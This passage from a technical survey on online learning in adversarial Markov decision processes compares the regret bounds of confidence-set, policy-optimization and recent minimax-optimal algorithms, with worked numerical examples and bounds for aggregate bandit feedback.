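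episodes on average. With the sizes of the first example, an accuracy of half a unit of loss and 99% confidence, this is about 2,900 episodes. The number of actions again appears as a plain factor, not inside a logarithm.

In long runs, an adversary that changes the losses every episode and reveals only those on the learner's path raises the minimax regret by at most a logarithmic factor. For losses that don't change over time, Zhang and colleagues proved that the lower bound min{H√(SAT), HT} is achievable for every number of episodes, up to logarithms. Zhang's algorithm reaches H√(SAT) against adversarial losses with only bandit feedback, up to logarithms and terms that matter only in shorter runs.

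## Upper bounds from confidence sets of transitions, and their extra factor √S

With bandit feedback and unknown transitions, the best upper bound on regret from 2020 until November 2026 was of order HS√(AT), which is √S times the lower bound. The algorithms that reach it keep a confidence set, a collection of transition functions consistent with the observed frequencies, and plan as if a favorable member of the set were the true one. The idea goes back to Burnetas and Katehakis in 1997, and most later algorithms follow the version in UCRL2, which Jaksch and colleagues designed for endless runs. The approach works well with adversarial losses, but the usual way of measuring the uncertainty in the set adds a factor of √S to the bound.

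### Rosenberg and Mansour's two algorithms

O-REPS needs the transition probabilities because they appear in its flow conditions. *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes* (Rosenberg and Mansour, 2019) loosens these conditions. Its algorithm, UC-O-REPS, may choose any occupancy measure whose transition probabilities are close enough to the observed frequencies. For a state-action pair with N visits and n′ possible next states, the differences may add up to at most √(2n′ ln(TSA/δ)/N), where δ is a small failure probability. Under full information, the regret of UC-O-REPS is at most of order HS√(AT), which improves on a 2012 bound of Neu, György and Szepesvári by a factor of √A.

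The proof separates the regret due to not knowing the transitions from the regret due to not knowing the losses. The second part is at most 2H√(2T ln(SA/H)), about the same as when the transitions are known. With S = 100, A = 10 and H = 10, this is 61√T, while HS√(AT) is 3,162√T even without its constant. Nearly all of the bound therefore comes from not knowing the transitions.

Bandit feedback adds a difficulty because importance weighting divides each observed loss by the probability of visiting that state-action pair, which depends on the unknown transitions. *Online Stochastic Shortest Path with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition Function* (Rosenberg and Mansour, 2019) divides by the probability under the learner's estimated model. The resulting loss estimate can be too high or too low, and the paper proves only a bound of order H^(3/2) · S · A^(1/4) · T^(3/4). If every policy reaches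 every state with probability at least β, the bound improves to HS√(AT)/β. Without that assumption, and ignoring constants, the bound stays above the largest possible loss, HT, until T exceeds H²S⁴A, or 10¹¹ episodes in the example.

### UOB-REPS

In 2020, Jin and colleagues removed the assumption and still obtained an upper bound of HS√(AT), using an algorithm called UOB-REPS (Upper Occupancy Bound Relative Entropy Policy Search).

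1. **Empirical transitions.** The learner counts its visits N(s,a) to each pair and how many of them led to each next state s′. The ratio of the two counts is the empirical probability P̄(s′|s,a). The learner recomputes these probabilities only when the count of some pair has doubled.
2. **Confidence set.** The set contains every transition function P̂ that differs from P̄ by at most ε(s′|s,a) for each triple of state, action and next state. Up to replacing N by N − 1, this width is 2√(P̄(s′|s,a) · λ/N(s,a)) + 14λ/(3N(s,a)), with λ = ln(TSA/δ). With probability at least 1 − 4δ, the true transition function stays in the set for the whole run.
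3. **Upper occupancy bound.** For each pair on its path, the learner computes u(s,a), the largest probability with which its policy could visit the pair under any transition function in the set. It works backward from the target state. For every earlier pair, it shifts as much probability as the widths allow toward the next states from which the policy is most likely to reach the target.
4. **Optimistic loss estimate.** The estimate is ℓₜ(s,a)/(u(s,a) + γ) for pairs on the path and 0 for all others, where γ is a small constant. As long as the set contains the true transitions, u is at least the true visit probability, so on average the estimate never exceeds the true loss. Underestimating the losses of rarely visited pairs encourages the learner to try them.
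5. **Mirror-descent update.** The learner updates its occupancy measure as in O-REPS, but it may now choose any occupancy measure whose transitions lie in the confidence set. The measure has an entry q(s,a,s′) for each triple, which keeps all the conditions linear.

The two-layer process with states s, x and y shows the effect of step 3. Suppose that T = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, that the learner has tried each action at s 10,000 times, and that the observed frequencies equal the true probabilities. The set then allows action 1 to lead to x with any probability from 0.754 to 0.846, and action 2 with any probability from 0.245 to 0.355. A policy that chooses each action at s with probability 0.5 and always takes action 1 at x visits that pair with probability 0.55, but u is 0.60. Ignoring γ, a loss of 1 gives an estimate of 1/0.60 = 1.67 when the learner visits the pair and 0 otherwise, so the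 estimate averages 0.92 instead of 1.

For state y, the true visit probability is 0.45 and the upper bound is 0.50. The upper bounds for x and y add up to 1.10, which no single transition function could produce. The two bounds therefore come from different transition functions, which complicates the regret analysis.

### Where the regret comes from

Let q̂ₜ be the occupancy measure that the learner chose for episode t, and let P̂ₜ be the transition function that q̂ₜ implies. The policy's true occupancy measure qₜ differs from q̂ₜ because the true transition function differs from P̂ₜ. Let q* be the occupancy measure of the best fixed policy, ℓ̂ₜ the estimate of the loss ℓₜ, and ⟨q, ℓ⟩ the sum of q(s,a) · ℓ(s,a) over all state-action pairs. The regret Σₜ ⟨qₜ − q*, ℓₜ⟩ is the sum of four terms.

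| Term | Definition | Bound, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy error | Σₜ ⟨qₜ − q̂ₜ, ℓₜ⟩ | HS√(AT) |
| Learner's bias | Σₜ ⟨q̂ₜ, ℓₜ − ℓ̂ₜ⟩ | HS√(AT) |
| Online-learning term | Σₜ ⟨q̂ₜ − q*, ℓ̂ₜ⟩ | √(HSAT) |
| Comparator's bias | Σₜ ⟨q*, ℓ̂ₜ − ℓₜ⟩ | at most 0 on average |

The online-learning term is the regret of mirror descent measured in estimated losses. The calculation is the same as for O-REPS. Both qₜ and q̂ₜ are at most u, because both of their transition functions lie in the set, so each pair still contributes at most 1 per episode to the stability term, and the result is again √(HSAT). The comparator's bias does no harm because the learner underestimates the best policy's losses on average. (Jin and colleagues prove a bound that holds with high probability rather than on average. The constant γ then adds terms of order √(HSAT) to the two biases.)

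In the example with S = 100, A = H = 10 and a billion episodes, the online-learning term is of order 3.2 million, the lower bound is of order 10 million, and HS√(AT) is 100 million. Learning from adversarial losses therefore adds much less regret than learning the transitions, even when the learner sees only the losses on its path. Zhang traces the excess over the lower bound to the occupancy error and the learner's bias, as do Li and Tsuchiya in their November 2026 paper.

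### What total variation distance costs

An identity called the simulation lemma expresses the occupancy error in terms of single transitions. For one episode it is

⟨qₜ − q̂ₜ, ℓₜ⟩ = Σ qₜ(s,a) · Σ ( P(s′|s,a) − P̂ₜ(s′|s,a) ) · V̂ₜ(s′),

where the outer sum is over pairs and the inner one over next states. V̂ₜ(s′) is the expected loss from s′ to the end of the episode under the learner's policy and P̂ₜ. It lies between 0 and H, so the inner sum is at most H times the total variation distance between the two distributions of the next state, which is half the sum of their absolute differences.

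The difference for a single next state is of order √(P(s′|s,a)/N), up to logarithms. Summed over n′ next states, this is at most √(n′/N), by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. A visit to a pair therefore adds at most about H√(n′/N) to the error. As a pair's count grows from 1 to N, the terms 1/√N add up to about 2√N. A layer with n states has nA pairs that share T visits, so its total is at most 2√(nAT). If all layers have S/H states, each layer contributes about

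H · √(S/H) · √((S/H) · AT) = S√(AT),

and the H layers together contribute HS√(AT).

Total variation distance correctly measures the error in the expected future loss only if the losses line up with the estimation errors, with a loss of H after every next state whose probability the learner overestimated and 0 after the others, or the reverse. With 100 equally likely next states and 10,000 observations, the total variation distance between the true and observed frequencies is about 0.04 on average, so the error in the expected future loss could be 0.04H. But if the future losses are fixed before the observations, at H for half of the next states and 0 for the rest, the estimation errors mostly cancel. The average error is then only 0.004H, which is smaller by a factor of 10, the square root of the number of next states.

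With S/H states per layer, this accounts for a factor of √(S/H) in the regret bound. The remaining √H, which brings the total to √S, comes from allowing the future loss to vary by as much as H at every step. An episode's total loss is at most H, so its expected value can't change by that much at every step, and a proof that tracks the variance can save √H.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, Azar and colleagues avoided both factors. They apply the estimated transitions to the value function of the optimal policy, which is fixed and doesn't depend on the data, and they use variances to improve the dependence on H. With adversarial losses, the relevant value function changes in every episode. It also depends on the current policy, which the learner computed from the same past transitions, so the analysis can't treat the errors and the future losses as independent. Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues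 (2026), in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs*, describe the problem as a mismatch between policies. The data come from earlier policies, which may rarely have visited the states the current policy visits.

The learner's bias leads to the same distance. Ignoring γ, its expected value in one episode is

Σ q̂ₜ(s,a) · ℓₜ(s,a) · ( u(s,a) − qₜ(s,a) ) / u(s,a) ≤ Σ ( u(s,a) − qₜ(s,a) ).

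Each u(s,a) is a visit probability under some transition function in the set, so its distance from qₜ(s,a) again depends on how far that function is from the true one. But the function differs between target states, which is why Jin and colleagues needed a tighter confidence set than the one in UC-O-REPS.

The older confidence set limits only the total change in the probabilities of all next states. For each target state, the most favorable model in the set could put that entire change on the one next state that leads to the target. Summing over targets then counts the same change many times, and the bound becomes HS²√(AT). The newer set limits the change for each next state separately, so an unlikely next state can gain only a little probability, whichever target the model is chosen for. The sum over targets then gives a bound of HS√(AT), which is smaller by a factor of S.

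The theorem for UOB-REPS gives a regret bound of HS√(AT ln(TSA/δ)), with probability at least 1 − 9δ. It omits a remainder that grows only logarithmically with T but contains higher powers of S, so the stated rate applies when T is large.

### Other algorithms with the same factor

Each mirror-descent step of UOB-REPS requires solving a large convex optimization problem, so several groups looked for updates that need less computation. In 2022, Dai and co-authors achieved a regret bound of HS√(AT) by randomly perturbing the estimated losses and choosing the best policy for the perturbed losses. For policy optimization, Luo, Wei and Lee (2021), in *Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs*, improved an earlier bound of order T^(2/3) to H²S√(AT), plus a term of order H⁴.

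They set the exploration bonus using the upper occupancy bound from UOB-REPS and a matching lower bound that they added. As the bonus passes backward through the layers, they multiply it by 1 + 1/H at each one. This makes the bonus in one layer large enough to cancel the errors of the next layer, including those that the next layer's bonus causes. Over H layers, the multiplication increases the total by less than a factor of 3. The extra H in their regret bound again comes from the size of the Q-values.

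Li and Tsuchiya removed this factor in October 2026 by combining their soft-minimum update with the confidence set of Jin and colleagues. The excess in their bound of √(HS(H + A)T) for known transitions no longer matters here, because the regret from learning the transitions is larger. In the example, the bound for known transitions is 141√T and HS√(AT) is 3,162√T.

| Year | Algorithm | Losses seen | Regret bound | Relative to H√(SAT) |
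|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Rosenberg and Mansour, UC-O-REPS | All | HS√(AT) | √S |
| 2019 | Rosenberg and Mansour, bandit version | On the path | H^(3/2) · S · A^(1/4) · T^(3/4) | √(HS) · (T/A)^(1/4) |
| 2020 | Jin and colleagues, UOB-REPS | On the path | HS√(AT) | √S |
| 2021 | Luo and colleagues, policy optimization | On the path | H²S√(AT) | H√S |
| 2026 | Li and Tsuchiya, policy optimization | On the path | HS√(AT) | √S |

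### How to read the gap

The upper bound HS√(AT) is √S times the lower bound H√(SAT). Both bounds grow as H√(AT) when S is fixed, so the dependence of the minimax regret on H, A and T was settled in 2020, up to logarithms and for long runs. The dependence on S remained open. A hundredfold increase in S raises the lower bound by a factor of 10 and the upper bound by a factor of 100, and the minimax regret could have grown by any factor in between.

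Rosenberg and Mansour noted in 2019 that their bound's dependence on A and T was optimal. As a target for future work they named √(HSAT), which is smaller than their bound by a factor of √(HS). No algorithm can reach that target when each layer has its own transitions, because the lower bound is then larger by a factor of √H. Jin and colleagues compared their result with this larger lower bound and posed the remaining factor of √S as an open problem, noting that it exists even under full information.

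The next table shows the gap for A = 10 and H = 10, without constants and logarithms. The last two columns give the number of episodes after which each expression falls to 1% of the largest possible loss.

| States S | H√(SAT) at T = 10⁹ | HS√(AT) at T = 10⁹ | Gap | Episodes for H√(SAT) | Episodes for HS√(AT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁷ | 10⁸ | 10 | 10⁷ | 10⁹ |
| 10,000 | 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ | 100 | 10⁹ | 10¹³ |

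With 10,000 states, the upper bound after a billion episodes equals HT, the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. HS√(AT) is larger than H√(SAT) by a factor of √S. Because regret per episode falls only as 1/√T, a learner would need S times as many episodes, here 10,000 times as many, to get the same guarantee from HS√(AT) as from H√(SAT).

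## Algorithms that reach the lower bound when transitions are unknown

The extra factor of √S in HS√(AT), compared with H√(SAT), comes from the confidence-set algorithms, not the problem. A 2024 result removed it under full information but added factors of H. In November 2026, two algorithms reached H√(SAT) with only bandit feedback, up to logarithmic factors and when T is large. Earlier proofs used total variation distance to measure the main transition error, and the two new proofs each replace that step in a different way.

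### Counting value functions

The transition error depends on how many value functions the estimated transitions must be accurate for. In one layer with n states over T episodes, each visit to a state-action pair adds an error equal to the expected value of the next state under the estimated transitions minus its expected value under the true ones. If the value functions did not depend on the data, these errors would mostly cancel and total about H√T. If the value functions could be any of K candidates, the total for the worst candidate would be about H√(T ln K).

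Total variation distance covers every function with values between 0 and H. The extreme functions assign 0 or H to each next state, so there are 2ⁿ of them. Choosing one for each of the layer's nA state-action pairs gives 2^(n²A) combinations, so ln K is of order n²A. The error is then Hn√(AT) per layer, and summing over layers gives the confidence-set bound of HS√(AT).

*Narrowing the Gap between Adversarial and Stochastic MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Tiapkin, Chzhen and Stoltz, 2024) reduced the number of candidates under full information. Its algorithm, APO-MVP, starts a new epoch whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair reaches a power of two, updating that pair's estimated transitions and starting to learn from the losses afresh. After each episode, it works backward from the last layer to compute how much better or worse each action is than the current policy under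 the estimated transitions. It passes these values to a separate copy of Hedge, or a similar algorithm, in each state.

Because the calculation runs backward, a layer's value function depends only on the losses, the transitions observed from that layer onward, and the record of which visit counts doubled in which episode. For any fixed record, the transitions that lead into the layer are fresh data, and their errors cancel as they would for a fixed function. It is therefore enough to count the possible records. At most about SA log₂(2T) doublings can occur, each in one of T episodes, so ln K is of order SA, up to logarithmic factors. Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced this argument earlier for losses that never change, and call the records profiles.

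Each layer then contributes an error of order H√(SAT). A finer analysis shows that the sum over all layers has the same order, because the variance of an episode's total loss is at most H² however many layers contribute to it.

The argument holds only for an oblivious adversary. If the adversary could react to the observed transitions, the value functions would depend on those transitions through the losses, and the errors might no longer cancel. Tiapkin and colleagues point out that the older algorithm UC-O-REPS does not have this restriction.

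Later papers quote this bound with different powers of H. The theorem gives √(H⁷nAT), where n is the number of states per step. In the notation used here, n = S/H, so the correct form is H³√(SAT), which Zhang and Li and Tsuchiya quote. Kulkarni and colleagues quote H^(7/2)·√(SAT), although their S also counts the states of all layers.

APO-MVP's regret bound has this high power of H because the algorithm subtracts an exploration bonus of up to H from the loss at every step, so its value estimates can reach H² in size. Truncating these estimates at H would invalidate the performance difference lemma, which the proof relies on. The bound improves on HS√(AT) only if S exceeds H⁴, which is 10,000 when H = 10.

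### From H³ to H^(3/2)

Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour (2026), in *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs*, lowered the bound to order H^(3/2)·√(SAT), still under full information. They start from a general reduction that restarts an algorithm for known transitions in each of m epochs. If the original algorithm has regret R√T, the restarted one has regret at most R√(mT), which is about R√(SAT) because m is of order SA up to a logarithm. An algorithm that computes its policy backward through the layers and has regret H√T for known transitions would therefore give H√(SAT) for unknown ones. O-REPS has regret of order H√T, up to logarithms, but the reduction does not apply to it because its update links all layers.

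Schlisselberg and colleagues' own algorithm, VOPO, does work backward. Three changes bring it closer to the target than APO-MVP.

- **Smaller bonuses.** For a pair with N visits, APO-MVP uses a bonus of about H/√N, so that it never overestimates the best policy's loss. These bonuses alone add up to H^(3/2)·√(SAT). VOPO uses β/N, capped at H. It may then overestimate the best policy's loss by order H²/β per episode, but the bonuses add up to only about βSA. With β = H√(T/(SA)), both totals are of order H√(SAT).
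- **No rescaling.** With the bonuses included, losses can be about H + 1 in size, and scaling them back to the range from 0 to 1 would multiply the regret by H. VOPO instead keeps its learning rate below 1/(12H(H + 1)), which affects only the additive term.
- **Variances instead of squares.** The stability term in each state is η times the variance of the Q-values across actions. If each variance is bounded by H², the H layers contribute ηH³T. Along the learner's own path, however, the variances add up to at most H² per episode, which gives ηH²T.

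The last change has a familiar problem, because the performance difference lemma weights each state by how often the best policy visits it rather than how often the learner does. VOPO therefore gives each state a second bonus equal to its stability term. The bonus cancels that term for the best policy and leaves only a term weighted by the learner's visits. With known transitions, the regret is then at most H ln A/η + 6ηH²T, or about H^(3/2)·√(T ln A).

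A factor of √H remains, and Schlisselberg and colleagues explain it with an example. In the first half of each episode, the learner faces H/2 independent expert problems, and in the second half it faces a single expert problem with losses as large as H. If all states share one learning rate η, the losses can be chosen so that regret is about H/η in the first half and ηH²T in the second. No choice of η brings the total below order H^(3/2)·√T, so an improvement seems to require learning rates that differ between states.

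### Visit probabilities from later episodes

Under bandit feedback, counting records no longer works. The losses the learner sees in a later layer depend on where earlier transitions took it, so a value function estimated from those losses depends on all layers. The learner also needs the probability q that its policy visits a state-action pair, because importance weighting divides the observed loss by q.

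UOB-REPS bounds q using earlier episodes, while Kulkarni and colleagues estimate 1/q from later ones. If the learner kept its policy fixed, it could count the episodes until it visited the pair again, and the average count would be 1/q. This method is called geometric resampling and was introduced by Neu and Bartók. But keeping the policy fixed for that long would slow learning.

In geometric resampling with rejection, the learner continues to update its policy and corrects for the change. It accepts each later episode with probability

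½ · Π π_old(a|s) / π_new(a|s),

where the product covers the steps up to and including the layer of the pair. This is half the ratio of the path's probabilities under the old and new policies. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, so the learner needn't know them.

For example, in the two-layer process with states s, x and y, the old policy chooses actions uniformly in every state, so it visits the pair (x, action 1) with probability 0.275. The new policy differs only at s, where it takes action 1 with probability 0.4 instead of 0.5.

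- It reaches the pair through action 1 at s with probability 0.4 · 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.16. The learner accepts such an episode with probability ½ · 0.5/0.4 = 0.625.
- It reaches the pair through action 2 at s with probability 0.6 · 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.09. The learner accepts such an episode with probability ½ · 0.5/0.6 = 0.417.

An episode is thus a success with probability 0.16 · 0.625 + 0.09 · 0.417 = 0.1375, which is half of 0.275. The learner waits 7.27 episodes on average for a success, and half of that is the correct importance weight, 1/0.275 = 3.64. The learner cannot use earlier episodes for this because the old policy depends on them.

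The acceptance probability must not exceed 1, so the policies have to stay close to one another while the learner waits. Applying a large loss estimate all at once would change the policy too much, so the learner spreads it over the waiting period, adding half of the observed loss, summed from the state-action pair to the end of the episode, in every episode of that period. The proof treats this as delayed feedback, and the delay adds regret of at most about H times the usual stability term.

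For pairs with a visit probability below about ηH³, the wait would be too long. The learner makes no estimate for these pairs and covers the error with an exploration bonus. Confidence sets still determine which pairs these are and how large the bonuses must be, but their width affects only the additive term. The penalty is about H/η and the bonuses add up to ηH⁴SAT, so the best choice of η gives

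H^(5/2)·√(SAT).

This was the first bound for bandit feedback with the right dependence on S. It is smaller than HS√(AT) only if S exceeds H³.

### Charging the optimizer for transition errors

In November 2026, Li and Tsuchiya removed the remaining factors of H. Unlike the three algorithms above, theirs uses follow-the-regularized-leader over occupancy measures, with an entry q(s,a,s′) for each combination of state, action and next state. The optimizer therefore chooses both actions and transition probabilities, with the transition probabilities restricted to narrow ranges around their estimates.

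Suppose that the learner takes action a in state s and moves to s″. The temporal-difference (TD) error is the estimated value of s″ minus the value that the model predicted,

V̂(s″) − Σ P̂(s′|s,a) · V̂(s′).

In the two-layer process, suppose the estimated values of x and y are 0.5 and 0.6. If the model puts the probability of reaching x after action 1 at 0.9 when the true probability is 0.8, it predicts an average of 0.51. The true average is 0.52, so the TD error averages 0.01, which is how much the model underestimates the loss on each visit. Earlier proofs bounded the sum of these underestimates by the width of a confidence set, which caused one of the two factors of √S.

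Li and Tsuchiya instead add the TD errors to the optimizer's losses. After the transition above, the loss of the pair rises by V̂(s″)/q̂(s,a), where q̂ is the current occupancy measure, and the loss of each triple (s,a,s′) falls by V̂(s′)/q̂(s,a). Apart from a small correction, the two changes cancel on average for an occupancy measure with the true transitions. If its transitions lead too often to states with low values, the reduction is too small and a positive loss remains. A wrong choice of transitions therefore increases the optimizer's loss, just as a wrong choice of actions does, and the optimizer's regret bound covers both.

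Because the optimizer can correct the model, the estimated transition probabilities don't have to keep getting more accurate. The learner estimates each transition's probability once, after seeing the transition a fixed number of times, and never changes the estimate. Before it makes that estimate, it ignores everything after that transition in an episode.

The other factor of √S came from dividing losses by an upper bound on the visit probability. Li and Tsuchiya avoid this by refining the method of Kulkarni and colleagues. They give each observed loss a weight, initially 1, and in every later episode pass the optimizer the loss times its current weight, divided by c. The weight then falls by a fraction q̃/c, where q̃ is the ratio of action probabilities, without the factor ½, if the learner visits the pair again, and 0 otherwise.

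In the example, q̃ is 1.25 with probability 0.16 and 0.833 with probability 0.09, so it averages 0.275. With c = 10, a loss of 1 contributes 0.1 in the first episode after it is observed. Each later contribution is smaller by 2.75% on average, so over an unlimited run they add up to 0.1/0.0275 = 3.64, again the correct weight. The algorithm's actual c is 256 times a logarithm, which spreads the contributions over many more episodes. Because the weight shrinks gradually, the algorithm doesn't need rules for when an estimate starts and stops or how many can run at once. If the policy has changed too much since the loss was observed, the learner replaces q̃ with an upper bound from its transition estimates. Such changes are rare enough that the replacement does not affect the order of the regret.

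Noise from the TD errors raises the stability term from ηSAT, its value for O-REPS, to ηHSAT. The penalty is still about H/η, so tuning η gives regret of order H√(SAT) instead of √(HSAT).

### Errors that are products of two errors

Zhang keeps the confidence sets of UOB-REPS but makes the remaining errors products of two small quantities. The algorithm's name, B²OMD, stands for Bias-Injected Block Occupancy Mirror Descent. Its analysis measures the difference between two distributions μ and ν of the next state by the squared Hellinger distance,

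Σ ( √μ(s′) − √ν(s′) )².

After N visits to a state-action pair with n possible next states, the squared Hellinger distance between the true and observed frequencies is of order n/N, while the total variation distance is of order √(n/N). In the example with 100 equally likely next states, going from 10,000 visits to a million reduces the total variation distance from 0.04 to 0.004, and the squared Hellinger distance from 0.0025 to 0.000025. Summed over all visits, 1/N grows only as ln N, so errors on the scale of the squared Hellinger distance add up to a total that grows only logarithmically in T.

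To reduce the occupancy error to this scale, Zhang adds a bias to each loss that mirror descent receives. The bias is the expected value of the next state minus the value of the current state. The table shows the result for the two-layer process, with losses averaged over the 100 red and blue episodes. The current policy chooses actions uniformly, and the values of s, x and y are 0.545, 0.5 and 0.6.

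| State and action | Average loss | Expected next value | Value of current state | Shifted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s, action 1 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.545 | −0.025 |
| s, action 2 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.545 | 0.025 |
| x, action 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| x, action 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| y, either action | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The shift lowers every policy's expected loss by 0.545, the value of the start state, so the differences between policies stay the same. The best fixed policy's loss, for example, falls from 0.44 to −0.105. Under the current policy, the shifted losses average zero in every state, so a wrong estimate of how often this policy reaches x has no effect on its estimated loss. In practice the learner also has to estimate the values, and the remaining error is the transition error times the error in the values.

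The learner needs several episodes with the same policy to estimate the shift. B²OMD keeps its policy for a block of 2m episodes, where m is S/H rounded up, and splits the block into two halves. It estimates the values from the losses in one half and the expected next value from the transitions in the other, so that the two estimates are independent. The algorithm tosses a coin to choose which half to use for which estimate, because the adversary may have made the losses larger in one half than in the other.

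The split also reduces the learner's bias from dividing by an upper bound u on the visit probability q. In the earlier example with u = 0.60 and q = 0.55, the UOB-REPS estimate of a loss of 1 averages 0.92. B²OMD multiplies the estimate by 1 + (u − q̃)/u, where q̃ is now the observed frequency of visits in the other half of the block. Leaving aside a small constant in the denominator, the average becomes

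1 − (1 − q/u)² = 0.993.

The relative bias is thus squared, from about 8% to 0.7%.

The estimated shift is noisy, and this noise could still increase the regret by a factor of √H. With only an entropy regularizer, the noise can contribute up to order H² for every state-action pair, even rarely visited ones, and the regret is of order H^(3/2)·√(SAT). Zhang adds a log-barrier, which limits how much small visit probabilities can change, so each pair's noise contributes in proportion to its visits. The stability term is then of order ηH²T and the penalty of order SA/η, up to logarithms. Choosing η to balance them gives regret of order H√(SAT). Li and Tsuchiya also add a log-barrier, to control the noise from their TD errors.

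### Two matching algorithms compared

The last column of the next table gives the approximate number of episodes after which the leading term exceeds the additive term for S = 100 and A = H = 10. The table omits constants and logarithms.

| Year | Algorithm | Losses seen | Guarantee | Leading term | Additive term | Leading term larger after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Tiapkin and colleagues, APO-MVP | All | High probability | H³√(SAT) | H²SA | 10 |
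| 2026 | Schlisselberg and colleagues, VOPO | All | In expectation | H^(3/2)·√(SAT) | H³S²A | 10¹⁰ |
| 2026 | Kulkarni and colleagues | On the path | High probability | H^(5/2)·√(SAT) | H⁴S²A | 10¹⁰ |
| 2026 | Li and Tsuchiya | On the path | High probability | H√(SAT) | H²S³A² · max{SA, H²} | 10²¹ |
| 2026 | Zhang, B²OMD | On the path | In expectation | H√(SAT) | S⁵A | 10¹⁷ |

Both matching algorithms need only bandit feedback, yet their leading terms are smaller than those of the two full-information algorithms in the table.

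Li and Tsuchiya's bound holds with high probability, which is a stronger guarantee than Zhang's bound in expectation. A high-probability bound implies one in expectation, because regret never exceeds HT and the learner can set the failure parameter δ to 1/T. A bound in expectation still allows a small chance of very high regret. But Zhang's leading term has the smaller logarithmic factor, √(ln(SAT)) compared with ln²(SAT/δ). For the example at T = 10²¹ and δ = 1%, these factors are about 7 and 3,600. Li and Tsuchiya's logarithmic factor is therefore far larger than the factor √S = 10 that their algorithm removes.

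B²OMD also requires less computation. Both algorithms solve convex optimization problems with up to S²A variables, but Li and Tsuchiya's algorithm solves one every episode, while B²OMD solves one per block, which is every 20 episodes in the example. As written, Li and Tsuchiya's algorithm also updates a weight in every episode for each loss observed so far. It observes up to H losses per episode, so the total work on weights grows as T². The policy-optimization algorithms don't solve such a problem, but it is an open question whether policy optimization can also reach H√(SAT).

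If SA is at least H², Li and Tsuchiya's additive term is H²A²/S times Zhang's. In the example, this makes it 100 times larger, but Zhang's would be larger if there were more than H²A² = 10,000 states.

### How long is a long run?

Li and Tsuchiya's additive term comes from transitions that the learner has not yet seen often enough to estimate their probabilities. Each of up to S²A such transitions can add H to the regret every time it occurs. The learner needs to see a transition B = 25 · ln(eSAT/δ)/ε² times to estimate its probability, where ε = 1/(100√(HSA · max{SA, H²})) is the relative accuracy. The additive term in the table is H · S²A · B, up to constants and the logarithm.

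In the example, ε is about 0.000003 and B is about 10¹⁴, including the logarithm. In any run shorter than B, no transition reaches that count, so the algorithm learns only from losses in the start state.

Ignoring logarithms and constants, the additive term is 10¹³, and the leading term exceeds it only after 10²¹ episodes (see the table). A computer that simulates a million episodes per second would need about 32 million years to run that many. The two terms of Zhang's bound are equal at 10¹⁷ episodes, which would take the same computer about 3,200 years.

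A bound becomes useful once it falls below HT, the largest possible loss, which can happen before its leading term dominates. Leaving out constants and logarithms again, Zhang's bound falls below HT after about 10¹⁰ episodes, and Li and Tsuchiya's after about 10¹². Both take longer to fall below the older UOB-REPS bound, HS√(AT), which is 3,162√T here. If we assume that UOB-REPS has no additive term, Zhang's bound is smaller after about 10¹⁵ episodes and Li and Tsuchiya's after about 10¹⁹.

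"Minimax optimal" therefore describes how regret grows as T increases with S, A and H fixed. In that limit, H√(SAT) is the right order against an oblivious adversary, up to logarithmic factors. The new theorems do not cover adversaries that react to earlier episodes, but the UOB-REPS bound of HS√(AT) still holds against them.

For shorter runs, the minimax regret against adversarial losses is still unknown. The best upper bounds have additive terms with high powers of S, and nobody has shown whether any such term is necessary. When the losses never change, the algorithm of Zhang, Chen and colleagues matches the lower bound for every T, up to logarithms.

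## When only the total loss is shown, or losses arrive late

Ordinary bandit feedback gives the learner a separate loss for every step as soon as the episode ends. Weaker feedback may reveal only the sum of these losses, or reveal them many episodes later. Showing only the sum multiplies the lower bound for known transitions by H, while delays add a term that depends on neither S nor A. The factor √(AT) remains in both cases. It disappears only under stricter limits on feedback, when the learner sees comparisons instead of losses or doesn't see its own path.

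### Many bandits and one number

Under aggregate feedback, the learner sees its path and the total loss along it. Lancewicki and Mansour (2025), in *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, give the example of a long conversation with a language model that the user rates only at the end. Their lower bound builds on the multi-task bandit problem, in which a learner pulls one arm from each of H bandits with A arms in every round and sees only the sum of the H losses. An MDP with one state per layer is the same problem, because the learner learns nothing from its path.

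Cohen, Hazan and Koren (2017), in *Tight Bounds for Bandit Combinatorial Optimization*, proved that regret in the multi-task problem is at least of order H²√(AT), up to a logarithmic factor. In each bandit, one arm is better by ε. In every round the adversary draws a single random number Z from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and adds it to all the losses. The good arms have loss ½ − ε + Z and the others ½ + Z, so the learner sees

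H/2 + HZ − ε · (number of good arms pulled).

The noise in this sum has standard deviation Hσ. Two normal distributions with that standard deviation and means ε apart have a KL divergence of ε²/(2H²σ²), which is the evidence from one pull of a good arm. If the arm had no advantage, the learner would pull it T/A times on average, as in the ordinary bandit proof. With ε = ½σH√(A/T), the evidence over the whole run is therefore only 1/8. By Pinsker's inequality, the learner pulls the good arm of each bandit in at most T/A + T/4 rounds on average, which is at most three quarters of them. The regret is then at least

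¼ · εHT = σH²√(AT)/8.

The adversary makes learning harder by using the same noise for all bandits. The learner sees only the sum of the losses, in which shared noise adds up to H times its original size, while independent noise would partly cancel. If the learner saw the losses separately, it could remove the shared noise by subtracting one loss from another. Audibert and colleagues had used independent noise and conjectured that the resulting bound was tight. The table compares the cases, leaving out constants and logarithms.

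| What the learner sees | Noise in the observation | Largest gap ε the adversary can hide | Regret εHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss | 1 | √(A/T) | H√(AT) |
| The sum, independent noise | √H | √(HA/T) | H^(3/2) · √(AT) |
| The sum, shared noise | H | H√(A/T) | H²√(AT) |

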